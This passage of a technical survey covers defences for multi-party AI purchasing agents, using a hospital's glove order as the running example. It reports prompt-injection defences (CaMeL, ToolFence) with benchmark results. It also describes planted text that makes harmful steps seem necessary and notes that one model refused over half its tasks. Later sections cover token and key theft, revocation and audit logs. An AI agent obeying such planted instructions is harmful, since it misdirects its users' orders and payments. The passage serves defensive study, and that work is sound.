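| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

Using CaMeL in each agent cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. Fable 5's completion figures exclude the tasks it refused, which were more than half of the 97. If refusals count as failures, its completion rate fell from 69.1% to 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

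Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in completed tasks as modest for the strongest models, but it looks larger from the operator's side. GPT-5.5 completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, even though none of the attacks had worked on it without protection. On a second benchmark, involving industrial equipment, Fable 5's score fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. An operator might still accept this loss to get a guarantee that also covers attacks missing from the benchmark. The loss might be smaller for a purchasing agent that performs the same few steps every day, because the operator could write and test the program in advance.

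Most failures occurred because the planning model had to choose every step before seeing any results. If an agent is ordering gloves and they are out of stock, it can't improvise unless the program has a step for that. In some tests, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, and the program continued anyway.

Multi-CaMeL also assumes that agents form a hierarchy in which each one trusts the agent that calls it. That suits agents within hospital A, but supplier B can't see whether the hospital's interpreter keeps instructions and data apart. The current interpreter can also miss some indirect influence. B would be safer treating the hospital's whole message as data and using its own fixed program to determine the steps in an order.

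### Which defence costs less?

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, using Qwen3-max. Both reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0%. ToolFence lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.0 percentage points, while CaMeL lowered it by 23.2%. In a sample of 200 cases, the average run took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. ToolFence is the researchers' own system, so an independent test would be useful, but the gap is large.

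Both systems did much worse on AgentLAB, where an attack spreads its text over many records and makes the harmful action look like a normal step in the work. With Llama 3.3 70B, these attacks succeeded 82.1% of the time without a defence, 40.2% with CaMeL and 38.3% with ToolFence. ToolFence's rates with two other models were 29.4% and 20.1%. Sometimes its reviewing model approved a permission that was too broad because the planted text made the harmful step seem necessary. For the glove order, several false stock notices could gradually convince the agent that it must use an unfamiliar supplier.

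### Confirming the exact action

A person can stop some orders that pass every automatic check, but each approval should cover only one exact order, as in the Authority Protocol. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardized description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the approval.

The manager still has to notice a problem. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that attackers can lead people to approve an action without much thought because the agent has presented it as urgent. Li and colleagues write that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The approval screen should therefore take the supplier, amount and address directly from the order and leave out the agent's explanation of why it needs them.

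Asking a person to confirm an action doesn't help if the attacker has already deceived them. In a test of its permission rules, ToolFence accepted five of 285 unauthorized actions, all from one task. In that task, the user's own request listed the attacker's bank account as a new landlord's, so the account number came from the source the rules trusted most.

### Would capabilities solve the problem?

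Hardy concluded that the operating system should have used capabilities, which identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't give the compiler a capability for it, even if they knew the file's name.

This works for supplier B's records too. Hospital A's request would include a capability for hospital A's account, and B's agent would use only that to open the records. The hospital couldn't get the agent to open account 2093, because it has no capability for that account. B wouldn't need to compare the agent's rights with the hospital's, since the agent would have no general access to customer records.

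The argument is weaker when one agent holds several capabilities. Suppose B's agent serves hospitals A and C at the same time and has received a capability from each. An instruction planted in A's message could cause the agent to open C's account with C's capability. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes the general point that a program holding a token can use everything the token permits, whether or not that use follows from the request it is handling. Tymshare's programmers could have written into the compiler which capability belonged to which file, but a language model makes that choice while it runs, and the text it reads can influence it.

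The ToolFence test gives some support to both sides. Rules that specified only which tool the agent could use let through 254 of the 285 unauthorized actions. Those rules don't fairly test Hardy's idea, because permission to use a payment tool doesn't identify an account. Adding a rule about where sensitive values must come from stopped another 23 actions. Of the 231 that remained, 226 used a permission at the wrong stage of the task or after the agent had used it up. The researchers had deliberately added examples of both kinds, so the count is weak evidence of how common they are. But the test does show that naming the right target isn't enough if an agent can use the permission at the wrong time or too often.

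Capabilities therefore solve Hardy's original problem, but they don't ensure that an agent chooses the right one from the capabilities it holds. Giving the agent broad access instead would be worse, because a planted instruction could then affect every account. B can avoid the wrong choice by starting a separate agent for each request and giving it only that request's capability, so that an agent serving hospital A never receives hospital C's capability.

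Some tasks need several capabilities at once, such as combining orders from two hospitals to get a discount. For these tasks, a fixed program should decide which capability each step uses. CaMeL similarly fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted text.

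## What happens when a key or token is stolen?

A thief who has copied the token or key of hospital A's agent can order from supplier B without the agent, whereas an attacker who plants an instruction in a catalogue needs the agent to carry it out. The damage depends on what the thief has taken.

| Stolen item | What the thief can claim | What supplier B can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Any permission in that token, until it expires | An unusual location, program or number of requests |
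| Agent's private key | To be that agent, with every permission tied to the key | Unusual orders, although every signature is valid |
| Issuer's signing key | Any permission the issuer could grant, for any agent | Unusual orders, or a token that the issuer has no record of, if B asks |

### Stolen bearer tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

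Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attackers got into its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. The company says they then entered Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the attackers searched the copied data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Salesforce itself had no flaw and accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could search them for the network addresses and program names Google published. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens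 for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

In a theft disclosed in April 2026, attackers reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, through an AI tool called Context.ai. According to Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai in about February, and the attackers exploited its OAuth tokens for Google accounts. Vercel said in a bulletin, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise* (2026), that the attackers took over an employee's Google account and reached settings that Vercel had not marked as sensitive. These settings belonged to a reportedly limited group of customer projects, whose owners could lose secrets even if they had never used Context.ai. Vercel published the identifier of the OAuth app involved so that other organizations could look for it.

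Static API keys carry the same risk and often stay valid longer. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users. Users received notices to revoke them. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who steal AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running language models at someone else's expense.

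### A stolen agent key

None of these reports describes the theft of one agent's private key, but the token designs show what a thief could do with it. In Niyikiza's design, the thief could use each token issued to that key until the token expired, and could create new tokens only within the same limits. A thief with the quote agent's key could therefore request glove prices but not buy gloves.

The loss is greater if the agent also uses the key to log in to the authorization server, because the thief could then keep requesting new tokens until the hospital blocked the key. Supplier B would see correct signatures throughout, so the hospital might not discover the theft until B delivered gloves that the hospital's agent had never ordered.

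### A stolen signing key

A thief with hospital A's signing key could write a token for 50,000 euros, name any agent as its holder and sign it. Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained a Microsoft key of this kind. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, found that the group signed its own login tokens and used them to read email. The group reached 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including the US Commerce Secretary's email, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

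Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It was still replacing keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still active.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that distinguished them. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the review ended in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

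The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then disabled the key, cleared stored data that could have kept the forged tokens working, corrected the software and replaced other signing keys.

An issuer can detect forged tokens by recording each token it issues and refusing any that isn't in its records. Google does this as far as possible, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the method doesn't extend to outside services that rely on the issuer's tokens. Supplier B has no copy of the hospital's records, so it would have to ask the hospital about each token. Some issuers also put private data into their tokens, and a forgery without that data raises an alarm. A thief who notices the data could copy it, so the absence of an alarm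 is only weak evidence that a token is genuine.

### A flaw that needed no stolen key

In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organizations. Microsoft's own services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users. An older interface didn't properly check which organization these tokens came from, so a token obtained in one organization could give access to another.

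Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw could have exposed every organization using Entra ID, except probably those in separate national clouds. An attacker could have impersonated an administrator and taken control of an organization's Microsoft services. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

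Microsoft received the report on 14 July and released a worldwide fix on 17 July. In August it restricted who could obtain these tokens. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that neither Microsoft nor Mollema found evidence of abuse. Customers can't fully confirm this, because an attacker who only read data through the interface would have left no log.

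Supplier B would make a similar mistake if it accepted hospital C's genuine token for an order on hospital A's account.

OAuth token exchange has a related weakness, reported to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, explains that a compromised agent can combine a user's token from one task with an agent's token from another. The server may then sign a record of a delegation that never happened. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for each handover that identifies both agents and both the old and new tokens.

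### Tying a token to a key

Proof of possession protects against the theft of a token without its key. OAuth has two common ways to provide it. The first, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works as follows.

1. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts H(*pk*), a hash of the public key, into the token.
2. For each request, the agent signs a fresh proof:

   *s* = Sign(*sk*, method, address, time, unique number, H(token))

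3. Supplier B verifies *s* with the public key that arrives with the proof. It also checks that the key matches the hash in the token and that the proof matches this request.

The second method uses certificate-bound tokens. Each token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, and B compares it with the certificate the agent presented when it opened a mutual TLS connection. This requires no extra signature for each request, but it has the same problem with proxies as mutual TLS.

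The Drift thefts show why it matters where a key is stored. The attackers were inside the cloud environment that held Drift's tokens, so they might have taken ordinary key files as well.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the contents of the order, whereas Niyikiza's proof includes the tool's name and all its arguments.

Proof of possession doesn't help if a thief has the issuer's signing key, because the thief can generate a new key pair, write its hash into a forged token, and send B a valid proof.

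### Which protection limits which loss?

| Protection | Stolen bearer token | Stolen agent key | Stolen signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of possession | Makes the token useless without the agent's key | No help | No help |
| Short token lifetimes | The thief loses access at expiry, unless able to renew | Existing tokens soon expire, but the thief may be able to get more | No help, because the thief chooses the expiry date |
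| Hardware key storage | No help, unless the token is tied to a key | Makes the key hard to copy | Makes the key hard to copy |
| Separate keys | No help, unless the token is tied to a key | Limits the thief to one agent or role | Limits the thief to one customer or system |

Sweeney recommends token lifetimes of 15 minutes and allows at most an hour. The Drift attackers also had refresh tokens to renew their access, so a 15-minute limit on access tokens alone wouldn't have stopped them.

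Replacing a signing key frequently serves the same purpose as giving a token a short lifetime. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing keys automatically, for example every month. The stolen Microsoft key was about seven years old. Replacing a key only helps if suppliers also stop accepting the old one.

Hardware key storage keeps a private key in a separate chip or device that signs data on request without releasing the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend it where available but don't require it. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can still use the device to sign orders, but only until the hospital removes the intruder. The hardware can also fail. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated key storage for issuers but accepts that traditional hardware devices may not suit the largest systems.

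Niyikiza recommends different keys for agents that plan and agents that use tools. A thief who steals the ordering agent's key then can't use the planning agent's broader token. Separate keys protect less if the planning agent's key is stolen. That agent must itself have permission to order gloves in order to pass it on, so a thief with its key could order gloves too.

An issuer can also use a different signing key for each customer or system. Oracle's cloud service requires each customer to have its own key pair, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Separate keys work only if the receiving software checks that the right one was used. Microsoft already had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but its email service accepted the wrong one.

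### Withdrawing a token before it expires

When the hospital learns of a theft, it needs to tell supplier B to refuse the token. It can do this with a status list. The hospital gives each token a number and publishes a signed list with one bit for each number, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes without compression. B downloads the whole list and looks up the token in its own copy, so the hospital doesn't learn which token B is checking.

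Shared security signals are faster because the hospital contacts B. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an organization send a signed message when it ends a session or a credential changes. Kasselman and colleagues include the framework among the standards agents should use, and the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends it to cloud companies. The hospital and B have to set up the connection beforehand. If a message is lost, B may keep accepting the token, so a status list is a useful backup.

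Revoking a token should also stop every token derived from it. In an offline delegation chain, B receives all the tokens and can apply a simple rule:

accept only if {tokens in the chain} ∩ {revoked tokens} = ∅

If the hospital revokes the purchasing agent's token, B also refuses the quote agent and its helper, even if the hospital doesn't know the helper exists. Niyikiza describes the same principle but leaves the details to a possible companion document. Revoking the quote agent's token would stop its helper without affecting the purchasing agent.

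If the hospital revoked the grant for only one task, tokens for other tasks tied to the same key would remain valid. After a key theft, the hospital therefore has to revoke every grant that uses the key.

OAuth token exchange doesn't give B the earlier tokens, so the authorization server has to record which earlier token each new token came from. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends linking all tokens that come from one login and showing those links in customers' logs. The links also help investigators find everything a thief did with the tokens.

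A status list can't protect B if someone steals the hospital's signing key. The thief could give a forged token the number of a valid one, or leave the number out if B doesn't require it. B has to stop trusting the hospital's public key, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with the stolen key. The hospital should sign its status lists with a separate key, or the thief could forge those too.

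The hospital then needs to give B a new public key. In a routine replacement, the hospital can sign the new key with the old one, but after a theft, the thief could also use the old key to sign a key of their own. The two organizations therefore need another way to confirm the replacement, such as a phone call to a known contact or a backup key exchanged in advance.

### How long can a revoked token still work?

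Suppose a stolen token has 60 minutes left and supplier B accepts status data up to 10 minutes old. The hospital signs a status list at 12:00, and B downloads it immediately. Just afterwards, the hospital revokes the token and publishes a new list. B may continue to use the old list until 12:10, so

longest use after publication = min(time left on token, maximum age of status data)
= min(60, 10) = 10 minutes

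If the token had only four minutes left, the answer would be four minutes. If B never checked for revocation, it would be 60.

B must measure the list's age from when the hospital signed it. If B counted from the download instead, it could keep a list that was already eight minutes old for another ten, and a revoked token could work for up to 18 minutes. B must also refuse orders when it can't get a recent enough list, or revoked tokens could keep working past the ten-minute limit. An outage could then block genuine orders, but the hospital can reduce this risk by putting copies of the list on several servers. The signature lets B detect a tampered copy, whichever server it came from.

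The calculation starts when the hospital publishes the revocation, but the thief may have been using the token for much longer:

total use = time until publication + remaining use after publication

In the Drift case, the known misuse began as early as 8 August, and the companies revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days later. Reducing the maximum age of status data from ten minutes to one would have saved at most nine minutes. Faster detection would have saved much more time. Short token lifetimes help even when nobody detects the theft, provided the thief can't renew them.

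### Ask the issuer or check offline?

Sweeney considers even a limited delay in revocation unacceptable because attackers can manipulate agents through the text the agents read. In Sweeney's design, a delegation server stores the user's OAuth tokens and API keys. The agent receives only a short-lived token tied to its own key and asks the server to perform each action. If the user revokes that token, the server must stop accepting it within one second and all tokens derived from it within five. These requirements come from an individual draft from July 2026, which includes no measurements showing whether a busy server can meet them.

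Reece, by contrast, objects that contacting the issuer each time adds delay, creates dependence on the issuer and reduces privacy. Niyikiza also accepts less precise revocation so that agents and suppliers can keep working when the authorization server is unavailable.

How much the privacy objection matters depends on who runs the server. If hospital A runs it, the hospital mostly learns what its own agent is doing, which it may want to know anyway. If an outside company runs it for hundreds of hospitals, that company can see all their purchases.

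A shared delegation server would also be an attractive target because it would store tokens for many customers, like the company the Drift attackers took tokens from. Sweeney correctly argues that an agent without credentials has nothing for an attacker to steal, but the tokens could still be stolen from the server. The server would need protection comparable to that of a signing key.

Supplier B can choose how to check a token's status based on the request. For price requests, ten-minute-old status data is probably good enough, since a thief would gain only a few more quotes. For an instant payment or a transfer of patient data, B should ask the issuer, because it can't undo the action. Ordered gloves leave the warehouse hours later, so B can accept the order using its stored status list, then check a fresh list before shipping and cancel the order if the hospital has revoked the token.

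## Can the parties later prove who authorized what, and at what cost to privacy?

Suppose hospital A's purchasing agent asks a procurement firm's agent to find gloves, and the firm's agent orders them from supplier B. 500 boxes arrive with an invoice for 4,500 euros, but the purchasing manager says the request was for 50 boxes. The order passed every check because the hospital had allowed spending of up to 5,000 euros.

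| Party | What it has on record | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | The manager's request, the approval and the instruction its agent sent to the firm | The order that the firm's agent sent to B |
| Procurement firm | The instruction that arrived, its agent's steps and the order it sent | What the manager asked for |
| Supplier B | The order and token as they arrived, and the delivery | The instruction behind the order |

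The hospital's agent may have sent the wrong number, the firm's agent may have misread it, or B's software may have garbled the order. No party can determine from its own records which of these happened.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same problem for a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the traveller has to know which of the three agents went wrong.

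### Linking the records

In their design, each participant records its own part and adds identifiers that let someone fit the parts together afterwards. All records of one task share a trace identifier, and each record also names the one that led to it. For the gloves, the records might look like this:

| Record | Made by | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 (interaction) | Hospital A | The manager asks for 50 boxes | |
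| auth-1 (authorization transition) | Hospital A | The agent may now spend up to 5,000 euros | int-1 |
| del-1 (delegation) | Hospital A's agent | The firm's agent may order gloves until Friday | auth-1 |
| int-2 (interaction) | Both agents, separately | The hospital's agent tells the firm's agent what to buy | del-1 |
| act-1 (action) | Supplier B | An order for 500 boxes arrives | int-2 |

An auditor starts with act-1 and works back to the manager's request. If both copies of int-2 contain "50", the firm's agent probably made the mistake. If the hospital's copy contains "50" and the firm's copy "500", one copy is false, and the auditor needs the message itself, signed by the hospital's agent.

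Kühlewind and Birkholz want each service to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent describes it, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the agents. They also want an independent service to keep the records, because if an agent kept its own, its operator could later deny what they show and a third party couldn't prove otherwise.

They allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This needs no outside company, but each operator controls the store holding the evidence about its own agent. The copies help because the hospital can't change its version of int-2 without the change being detectable while the firm holds the original.

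### Hash-linked logs and receipts

A hash-linked log makes later changes visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*₁ = H(record₁)
*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, record₂)
*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, record₃)

The hospital signs *h*₃. If someone then edits the first record, all three hashes change and the signature no longer matches. But the hospital holds the signing key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again, and only someone who had kept the old *h*₃ would notice.

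A public transparency log can fill this role. The hospital sends it a signed statement, and the log returns a receipt that fixes the statement's position in the log. Such logs usually arrange entries in a tree, where each hash covers the two below it and the root hash covers every entry. A receipt needs only the hashes along one path to the root, which is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log with a million entries. B can check them without downloading the log.

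The log's operator could show the hospital one history and B another, so Kühlewind and Birkholz don't assume that one log is enough. Parties that need protection against a dishonest or compromised log can register the same record with several and check that the logs agree.

A receipt proves that a record existed when it was added to the log. If the hospital registered "50 boxes" on Monday, before the order, B can't plausibly claim that the hospital invented the number after the delivery. The same record registered on Saturday would be much weaker evidence. Under the draft, a record should be registered before it leaves the system where it originated, or as soon as the network allows.

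The receipt can't show that the record was accurate when it was written. If the hospital's software wrote "50" when the manager had typed "500", the log would preserve the error. Hardware attestation could identify the software that wrote the record, which helps if someone has examined that software and the hardware is sound.

An auditor also can't learn from a log about an event that nobody entered, though another party's records sometimes expose the gap. If act-1 refers to int-2 and the firm has no int-2, the auditor knows that a record is missing but not what it contained. If the firm and B both left the conversation out, there might be no trace of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to record what happened, or of operators colluding across all the roles.

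### The AUDIT proposal

Reece's eighth requirement also includes tamper-evident records that fit together across organizations, but no common format exists yet. The architecture by Kühlewind (Ericsson) and Birkholz (Fraunhofer SIT) is an individual draft with placeholder field names. It lists the record formats and the method of passing identifiers along as future work.

In May 2026 they and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), their request, argues that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture one aspect of what happened, but offer no shared way to connect what a user wanted with the authority an agent received and what it then did. The proposed charter left out auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so a standard along these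 lines would specify how the hospital should write a record, but not which events it must record or how long it must keep the records.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the document history of Kühlewind's proposal. The subject came back in November at IETF 127 in a "Birds of a Feather" session, a meeting to explore whether a topic deserves a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and gave the most time, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of scope and charter. Speakers on use cases covered individual users, companies' cloud systems, and the auditing of audio and text. The published agenda doesn't show whether the session brought a working group any closer.

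### What an approval record proves

Settling the dispute may depend on int-1 and auth-1, the records of what the manager wanted and approved. The sample approval record in the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz contains the agent's permissions before and after the approval, the time, the person and the trigger, "user_approval". For the gloves, such a record would show that the manager let the agent place orders, but not whether the manager approved 50 boxes or 500.

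Better evidence ties the approval to the words on the screen:

*s* = Sign(*sk*(manager), H(text), decision, time)

If the signed text was "500 boxes of gloves, 4,500 euros, supplier B", the hospital can't easily deny that someone with the manager's key committed to that order. If it was "Restock gloves as discussed", the signature is just as valid but doesn't establish the quantity, so the auditor also needs the conversation that "as discussed" refers to.

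Even the precise version can be disputed. The software might have displayed one text and had the manager sign another, which is why payment mandates rely on a confirmation screen that runs without a language model. A colleague might have used the manager's unlocked computer, or the manager might have read 500 as 50. The signature shows which text the key's holder committed to, but no cryptography can establish what that person understood.

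Kühlewind and Birkholz also want records of refusals, and of actions the agent took without asking a person for approval when it should have. A missing request for approval may matter more than a badly worded one. If the hospital's rules required a manager to confirm any order above 100 boxes and no confirmation exists, the auditor can identify the failure without guessing what anyone was thinking.

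The approved text may contain private or commercially sensitive details, so the draft lets a log hold only a hash of the text while the hospital keeps the text itself. The hospital must then keep it for as long as a dispute is possible. If the hospital deletes the text, the hash can confirm a copy found elsewhere, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its authority?

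Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who is responsible if an agent overspends or buys something its user had ruled out. Records help answer this, but who bears the loss depends on the law, which differs between countries.

In many legal systems, a business may have to honour a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the business itself gave the other side good reason to believe the representative had permission. This doctrine, called apparent authority, doesn't fit a program neatly because a program isn't a legal person. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024, instead attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other side can't rely on the action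 if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it.

Under a rule like this, B would have a weak claim to 6,200 euros if it had checked a token limited to 5,000, since B could see from the token that the hospital didn't expect such an order. B would have a good claim to payment for the 500 boxes, because they cost less than the limit and, unless 500 was an absurd quantity for this customer, B had no warning. The hospital and the procurement firm would then have to settle the loss between themselves, using the records of what one agent told the other.

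### What the records give away

The same records can also expose private information to outsiders. When an order crosses from one organization to another, the attached audit data can reveal roughly how large the task was, who took part earlier and how the work branched. For example, B could learn which procurement firm the hospital uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies already use similar tracing data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. Keeping only hashes in a transparency log doesn't fully solve the problem, because each entry still shows that something happened at a certain time.

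For a hospital this is mostly a commercial risk. Flanagan is more concerned about individuals. Someone might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without their current clients finding out. Browsing records might show that a person visited several airlines' websites, while an agent's instructions could show that the flight has to accommodate a medical condition, stay below a certain price and get the person to a job interview their employer doesn't know about.

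No single company needs all of that. But if every service receives the same identifier along with a statement of purpose, the services or a data broker could combine the information. An agent can declare that it is software without naming its user, but Flanagan worries that the further information exchanged to establish trust in the agent will identify the user anyway.

### A different identifier for each service

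One reply is to give every service its own identifier for the same agent. The hospital could compute

*id*(B) = HMAC(*K*, "supplier B")
*id*(D) = HMAC(*K*, "supplier D")

where only the hospital knows *K*. B receives the same value every time, so it can recognize a returning customer's agent and block it after bad orders. B and D can't match their records by comparing identifiers, although a shared delivery address or card number would still give the connection away.

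Suppliers that can't match their customer records also can't tell when the same agent has defrauded several of them. An agent that cheats five suppliers out of small sums looks like five unrelated agents with one complaint each. The hospital could connect the complaints, but it won't if it is responsible for the fraud.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest separate identifiers where services don't need to link records, and offer two further ideas for the audit data. The hospital could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless number when the order leaves its systems, and keep the key to that number in its own store. In a dispute, B would depend on the hospital to explain the number, and the hospital might have reason not to. Alternatively, the sender could encrypt the trace identifier for a particular auditor, who could read it without the hospital's help. That is fairer to B,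 but the parties have to accept the auditor before anything goes wrong, and the auditor can link everything it can decrypt.

### Showing part of a credential

Selective disclosure can keep the manager's name from B. In a simple version, the hospital adds a random value to each field, hashes the results and signs the list of hashes:

*s* = Sign(*sk*(hospital), H(*r*₁, "gloves, up to 5,000 euros"), H(*r*₂, "approved by J. Doe"))

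The agent gives B the first field and *r*₁. B recomputes the first hash, finds it in the signed list and knows that the hospital set this limit. B can't feasibly guess the manager's name from the second hash, because it doesn't know *r*₂.

If the order goes wrong, B can't identify the manager without the hospital's cooperation. But the signed hash has already fixed the name, so if the hospital later reveals *r*₂, B can confirm that the hospital hasn't substituted another employee. A court could order the hospital to disclose *r*₂, provided the value still exists.

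In this simple version, if the agent shows the same signed list to suppliers B and D, they can recognize it and link the two orders, even though each sees only part of the list. The BBS+ signatures in Zhou's agent certificates avoid this because the agent can generate a new proof for every supplier.

### Permission from someone unnamed

Flanagan points out that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For instance, a group of hospitals could issue credentials that prove only that a member of the group has authorized a glove purchase of up to 5,000 euros. B would check the proof against the group's public key and would not learn which member was buying.

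B would then have nobody to invoice in 30 days, so it would want payment in advance. It also couldn't tell ten hospitals that order once from one hospital that orders ten times, unless the credential included a number that B could recognize, which would let B link the purchases again. The group could keep the power to identify a member after a serious complaint. This would restore much of the accountability, but members would have to trust the group not to use that power to track their ordinary purchases.

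In the glove order, hiding the hospital's identity would achieve little, because B needs a delivery address. Hiding the manager's identity makes more sense, because B only has to know that hospital A is responsible for the order. The hospital can keep the record of which employee approved it and produce that record in a dispute. A person who uses an agent to read a public website may not need to prove anything. A service that asks for that person's name collects data about a possible disability, though it would never need to hold the person responsible for anything.
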